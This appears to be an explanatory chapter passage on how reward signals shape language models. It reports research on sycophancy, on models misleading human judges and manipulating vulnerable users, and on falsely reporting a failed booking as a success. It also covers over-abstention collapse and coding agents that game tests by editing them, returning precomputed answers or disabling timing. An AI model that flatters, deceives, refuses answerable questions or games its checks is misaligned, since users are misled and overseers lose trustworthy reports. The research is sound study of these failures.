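Chatbot users can also supply the training score by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. These clicks are easy to collect and come from the people the product is meant to serve. But people often approve of answers that agree with them, so training on approval can make a model *sycophantic*, meaning it flatters users or endorses their mistakes. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

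### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

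The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing rewards. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish the weights or report retraining the model without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the new reward caused.

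OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the data in training in some other way, but the company did not explain this.

Before the release, the company ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

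That A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use, so the test partly measured the same user approval as the new training score. It could show that approval had risen, but not whether the answers deserved it.

Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

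### How an added reward changes which answer wins

An invented example shows how a new reward can weaken an old one. A user shares a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer explains the flaw, and a flattering answer praises the plan. The primary reward is 1.0 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. The feedback reward, which predicts the user's approval, is 0.2 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The developer combines the two using a weight, w:

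total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × feedback reward

The candid answer scores 0.4 higher on the primary reward and 0.6 lower on the feedback reward. Its overall lead is therefore 0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w, which simplifies to 0.4 − w. The last column of the table comes from the formula for the ideal policy, with λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives the two answers equally often.

| Weight on feedback (w) | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
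|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 27% |
| 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 62% |

The flattering answer earns the higher reward only when w exceeds 0.4, but flattery becomes much more common at lower weights. At a weight of 0.30, the candid answer still earns the higher reward, yet the model flatters the user in 27% of its answers instead of 2%. The primary reward still favours candour by the same margin, but it has less weight.

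Several changes can look safe separately and cause trouble together. With the same numbers, if three unrelated changes each cut the candid answer's lead by 0.15, any one alone would raise the share of flattering answers to 8%, while all three would raise it to 62%. OpenAI wrote that each change in its update had looked beneficial on its own.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta tested several weights on user approval with real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. Each reward scored its own set of prompts, unlike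 in the invented example.

The researchers A/B tested the versions on at least a million prompts each. The helpfulness figures in the table come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

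Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this correlation, and the policy then began ending conversations that users had not finished. With the highest weight on hearts, it answered one user's repeated gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

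Answers also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed with more false claims. They found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little to prevent agreeable falsehoods if these had received more hearts.

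### What human judges and reward models favour

Older experiments isolate parts of the mechanism. They used models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures do not describe current chatbots.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether the data used to train reward models favored answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

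Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, other things being equal. The effect was modest, since no feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred. People also preferred truthful answers, which conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

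The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The researchers had used another of Anthropic's reward models to pick each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections were short and gave no details, so some of the preference was for fuller, more polished answers. Crowd workers usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and users who did might have been easier to flatter.

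Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling, the model adopted fewer wrong answers suggested by users and was less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated such mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more closely to whether the user liked the work. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

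### More approval without more correct answers

A model can also win approval by making a wrong answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 people who judged answers about long passages and 10 students who judged computer programs. The judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

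The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because their judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
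|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its mistakes became more convincing. On the reading questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with made-up evidence that people found more believable. After training, the programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

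The judges used all three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the scores used in training are a more likely cause of their mistakes than a lack of effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. But the study covered only two kinds of task and set tight time limits. Judges with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors.

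### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

A model may learn to treat users who approve of harmful answers differently from other users, even if they are only a small minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users played mostly by Llama 3 8B. They repeatedly trained another copy of Llama 3 8B on the conversations these users rated especially high or low.

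In one setting, simulated users asked for help with a problem such as drug use. Some approved of answers that encouraged the harmful habit, while the others approved of good advice. Background notes in the prompt described the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else good advice. It also learned to target these users when the notes did not say that they were gullible.

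The model could learn to give these users harmful answers because, under the formula for the ideal policy, the answers to a prompt depend on what that kind of user rewards, however rare such users are. Real training can spread a habit to other prompts, as it apparently did with ChatGPT's goblins, but here the other 98% of users rewarded good advice, which presumably stopped the harmful answers from spreading to them.

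When 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model's scores on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from those before training. This is unsurprising, because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful answers.

Attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding standard safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the problem in several settings, but it backfired when the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The model trained without the filter learned to report that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to discourage the user from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

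The simulated users approved of harmful answers because the researchers had instructed them to. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if such users exist and it can recognize them, but they don't measure how common such users are in reality.

### Whether preference training still increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when sycophancy grows. Suppose the user is wrong and the starting policy agrees with a probability of p. Under weak optimization, the change in that probability is approximately

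p × (1 − p) × (mean reward when agreeing − mean reward when correcting) / λ

Agreement increases if it earns more reward on average than correction. The size of the increase also depends on how undecided the model was. With a reward gap of 0.1 and λ at 1, a model that agreed half the time would agree about 2.5 percentage points more often, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 0.1 points more often. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreement earns less on average.

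This fits the experiment with two equally accurate reward models, where training hardly increased how often the policy followed wrong suggestions because neither reward model gave higher scores for doing so. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model had before preference training.

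Models show some sycophancy even before they are trained on user approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. They measured how strongly each model favoured its own answer and how far a user's suggestion moved it towards another. A suggestion that cuts the odds by a factor of 10 will make a model switch if it started at 5 to 1 in favour of its own answer, but not if it started at 20 to 1.

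The pretrained models already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models much more certain of their answers, so they switched less often when a suggestion came before the question, even though the suggestion generally influenced them at least as strongly as before.

The opposite happened when the user objected after the model had answered. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason to switch. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every version trained beyond pretraining gave them up more often than its pretrained model did at the same level of certainty, and the finished models abandoned 6% to 52% of the answers they had been most certain of. When the user instead named a specific wrong answer, the later versions adopted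 it in 61% to 100% of cases.

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced this behaviour. The next stage, DPO, reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, so preference training doesn't have one fixed effect on sycophancy. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Larger models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

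### When agreement and approval are useful

Models should sometimes agree with users or change their answers. A user who points out a real mistake wants the model to correct it, and someone nervous about an exam may want encouragement. Yao and colleagues point out that the certainty that helps a model resist bad suggestions when it is right also makes it resist correction when it is wrong. A low rate of changed answers is therefore not always a good sign. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers have not measured whether people perceive the answers in question as sycophantic.

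User approval also contains real information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, a 10-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day answers that received hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may keep using a product that is bad for them. Meta's reward model trained on hearts also predicted how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions across ten versions that Meta had not trained directly on hearts.

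Those versions had not learned to exploit the score, which may be why it predicted so well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, describes models that predicted whether users would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their scores largely agreed with the ordinary reward model's, but the developers judged the models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the button after a clarifying question and clicked it after the final answer, which led the thumbs-up model to favour long answers over questions. They also clicked it at the end of conversations, where flattery was common. The developers used these models only to provide extra scores for ranking sampled answers.

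## Right-or-wrong marking and confident guessing

Game points, reward models and thumbs-up clicks all give some responses the wrong score. When a question has a known answer, developers can largely avoid this problem with an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Many *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer, learn from these scores. But even a perfectly accurate checker can train a model to present guesses as facts, because it gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer.

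*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses this argument to explain why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist in finished models.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, giving it earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it will score higher than a model that always answers "I don't know".

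Kalai and colleagues aim the argument mainly at benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers use the results to choose between training methods and so tend to keep the ones that encourage guessing.

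When the same marking serves as the training reward, the effect is more direct, though the formula for the ideal policy does not predict it. Wrong answers and "I don't know" always earn 0, so on any single prompt they keep their original probability ratio, and only the correct answer becomes more likely. But habits can spread between prompts, as ChatGPT's goblin habit apparently did, so each lucky guess may also strengthen a general tendency to answer, even on questions where the model can only guess.

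OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns of the table show the points per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer, calculated from the post's percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
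|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The comparison shows that accuracy scores can obscure a large difference in wrong answers, but it doesn't show that right-or-wrong marking made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

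### Choosing a penalty

If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the penalty should therefore be

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 90% confident earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 30% confidence, it would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so it should abstain.

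Some school exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess freely when wrong answers lose no points and hold back when they lose many. If the penalty isn't stated, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the size of a penalty that neither model was told about.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives credit for abstaining instead. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error, the threshold is again 75%. The two schemes reward the same decisions, but they affect training differently because the gaps between rewards are four times smaller when abstaining earns credit. This has the same effect as making the KL weight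 λ four times larger.

The 2026 paper also tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

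### Scoring a stated confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. A *proper scoring rule* marks these reports so that a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability that its answer is correct. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

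If an answer is correct with probability p, its average Brier score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model controls q, and the first term on the right is smallest when q equals p. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average score is 0.21 when it reports 30% and 0.57 when it reports 90%.

The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with the usual mark for correctness:

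reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

A model that reports its confidence honestly earns p − p × (1 − p) = p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. Answers that are more likely to be right therefore always earn more, and the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19.

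Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, without a KL penalty. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the text often didn't contain enough information to answer.

The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across these groups, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The last two columns give averages over six datasets not used in training.

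| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, the term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

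The new reward improved calibration much more than prompting did. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

The Brier term gave users a more reliable warning about wrong answers on HotpotQA but didn't reduce the number of them. A developer would still have to decide which answers to withhold. That is harder on unfamiliar topics, where the calibration error was 0.21 and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

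### When models stop answering

Rewarding abstention directly is simpler, but the right reward can be hard to find. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of abstention rewards on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of −0.5, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model never abstained and got 49.1% of the questions right. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on every question. But with the same 0.3 reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "I don't know" 41% of the time and reduced its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%.

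The method failed on open-ended questions for a different reason. The models initially said "I don't know" so rarely that training had few such responses to reinforce.

Even a penalty for wrong answers that is ideal in theory can make a model refuse questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens using a simulated model that gets half of its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4.

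The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But early in training, the quickest way to raise the score is to answer less often overall, because the losses on hard questions far outweigh the gains on easy ones. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it gets little feedback on which questions are worth attempting. As the simulated model goes from answering about 88% of questions to almost none, its average reward rises from about −1.3 to 0, which looks like progress.

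The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Because the starting model already abstains 12% of the time, always abstaining adds only about 2.1 nats of KL divergence. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02 points, far less than the 1.3 points the model gains by not answering. The penalty also pulls the model back towards the starting policy less strongly as answers become rare.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the model continued to answer the easy ones.

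In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it began to recover after more than 6,000. The researchers chose question mixtures so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to use its first word to choose between answering and refusing. The results might differ if the model could refuse more naturally.

The training algorithm can also change the penalty's effect. A common method compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If only one response contains an answer and the rest abstain, this division keeps the sign of that answer's reward but discards its size. A penalty of 4.5 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold drops from 82% to 50%.

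This may help explain why other abstention methods such as TruthRL and *TIAR* (2026) did not collapse. Both used a penalty of 1, which the division leaves unchanged, and their training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them was worthwhile. *KARL* (2026) reports that methods of this kind still refuse too often and lose accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for refusing on the model's estimated chance of answering each question correctly, and lowers that reward when the model refuses too much overall.

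Che and colleagues instead recommend making the model answer every question during training and applying the confidence threshold only afterwards. They used a reward like that of Damani and colleagues but gave correctness twice the weight, so that the model would still have a clear incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they did not show that the model would state it reliably in words.

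### Other causes of hallucination

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, so right-or-wrong marking can't explain all of them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. In their account, marking explains why later training fails to remove hallucinations.

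The evidence for that second claim is less direct. The base model that Damani and colleagues used was badly overconfident before any reinforcement learning, and the earlier experiment with two equally accurate reward models showed that a learned reward can also teach fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 analysis does not separate a model's lack of knowledge from its incentive to guess. Its own experiment tries to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer.

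*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection, arguing that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining and "simply computes the next token". On this view, rewards can change the style of a model's output, but the model must still produce something. However, "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and the abstention experiments show that rewards can make it much more or less likely, though not that a model can always recognize when it should abstain.

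### Choosing a threshold people will accept

Even a well-calibrated model needs a threshold for how confident it must be to answer, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about an acronym may waste a minute, while a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could lead to an injury. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching each penalty to the actual harm is impractical, but argue that a stated threshold is useful for testing even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Users rarely state a threshold, so developers would have to choose a default for ordinary conversations. A biography with thirty claims is also harder to mark than a single date, because the model could be sure of some claims and unsure of others.

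Users may also dislike a model that often declines to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their choices could undo the effect of a penalty for errors. In the SimpleQA comparison, the more cautious model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer right ones, which suggests that caution can be worthwhile. But it left more than half the questions unanswered, and a benchmark score doesn't measure whether people would keep using such a model.

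## Passing tests as the reward for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program over many steps. Developers often train these agents on *verifiable rewards*, which are scores from a program that checks the agent's work. For code, this program is usually a set of tests that run what the agent wrote and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent earns the reward only if the tests pass.

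Rewarding a coding agent for passing tests involves no learned reward model, so confident wording or neat headings can't raise the score. But the tests are still a proxy for the task. An agent also works on a computer, often the one that holds the tests, so it can pass them in ways a chatbot can't.

### From a bug report to a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes how to produce such tasks in bulk. Each task starts with a change that programmers made to fix a reported problem in a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Software separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its broken state. The agent gets the broken project and a description of the problem. The tests can serve as a reward if they fail on the broken project and pass on the version with the original fix.

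This check shows that the tests fail without a solution and pass with one correct solution. They may still pass a wrong solution or fail another correct one. Some tests the Qwen team examined checked something unrelated to the description, and others required output containing the original programmer's typos. Some descriptions referred to private discussions that the agent could not read.

The team built an AI judge to find flawed tasks. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it usually solved. After the team removed the flawed tasks, training gave better results on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub problems, and similar results on a third.

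### Two ways to pass without solving the task

*Fitting the tests* means writing code that gives the right results in the cases the tests check but not in general. *Altering what is tested* means changing the tests, the scoring program or the way it compares results, so that the verdict no longer depends on whether the code works. Some agents also look up the published fix and copy it, which may produce working code without the agent having solved the problem.

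Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that tests only the outcome gives sound work and shortcuts the same score. Idealized training would leave the ratio of honest solutions to successful hacks unchanged, so the kind of task matters a great deal.

Suppose a policy hacks in 1% of its attempts. Hacks then make up about 2% of its passing attempts on a task it solves honestly half the time, but 91% on a task it solves honestly once in a thousand attempts. If the tests are faulty and no honest solution can pass, every passing attempt is a hack. Very hard tasks and tasks with faulty tests would therefore reinforce hacking most strongly, and the hacking could then spread to easier tasks, as the goblins apparently spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

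### Hacks in training and in METR's evaluations

OpenAI researchers observed such hacks while training reasoning models, and Baker and colleagues described them in March 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints some of the models' written reasoning. One model planned to make the function that checked its work always return "true". Another noticed that the tests only ran the main program and checked its return value, so it planned to report success immediately whenever the input was empty. These few selected excerpts show that models worked out hacks in words during training, but not how often they did so.

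METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often finished models hack. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it eventually hacked in every run. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its code instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing.

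Overall, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which may have made hacks easier to find. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 used different tools on them, so the comparison does not show why hacking was more common.

These rates depend on how well METR could detect hacking. On RE-Bench, researchers inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacks. Reading every run uncovered many more attempts to hack, because many had failed and so had not produced unusually high scores. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on runs from an older model, each missed hacks that the other found.

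o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations, so METR interprets the hacks as a habit from training. The model could often tell that it was doing something unwanted. When METR asked whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably defended its hacks.

METR also tested whether an extra instruction would prevent hacking on another task. It ran each version of the prompt 20 times on o3 and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reprints the results.

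| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped.

### Tasks that no correct program can pass

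Hacks are often hard to tell from clever solutions. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the task. For each task, they either changed one expected result to a wrong value or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told models to follow the written description, to stop and explain if a test conflicted with it, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore meant the model had violated its instructions.

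GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as creating an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

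Some of these violations are more serious than others. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test with a wrong expectation, corrected it and explained why. This broke the rule against editing tests, but it was more honest than writing code to satisfy the wrong expectation, and the cheating rate counts both.

Unlike METR, Zhong and colleagues found that instructions could have a large effect on cheating. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt but only 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and identify the faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The difference from METR's results may be partly because METR's added instructions mostly told the model what to avoid, while this prompt also told it what to do instead.

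Strict wording helped less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the contradictory tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. The researchers then let models end the task by flagging it for a person. This reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Tasks with an honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* can't show how often models hack when an honest solution exists, as it does for most real tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this with 13 models on tasks such as searching logs, repairing data and speeding up programs. It used a set of rules to search the record of each run for shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader or inventing the results of a skipped step.

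The tasks came in standard and hard versions, which offered the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard version. The table shows how often five of the models used the shortcuts.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
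| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate was higher on hard tasks for all 13 models, though the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable on their own. This fits the idea that hacks become more attractive as honest solutions become harder to find. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse: models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that a model may need to understand much of a complicated program even to cheat. Thaman's harder tasks required more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged.

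DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, while V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero hacked at a much higher rate, which suggests that reinforcement learning increased hacking. But their training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats this as an association, not proof.

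### Measuring how closely code fits the tests

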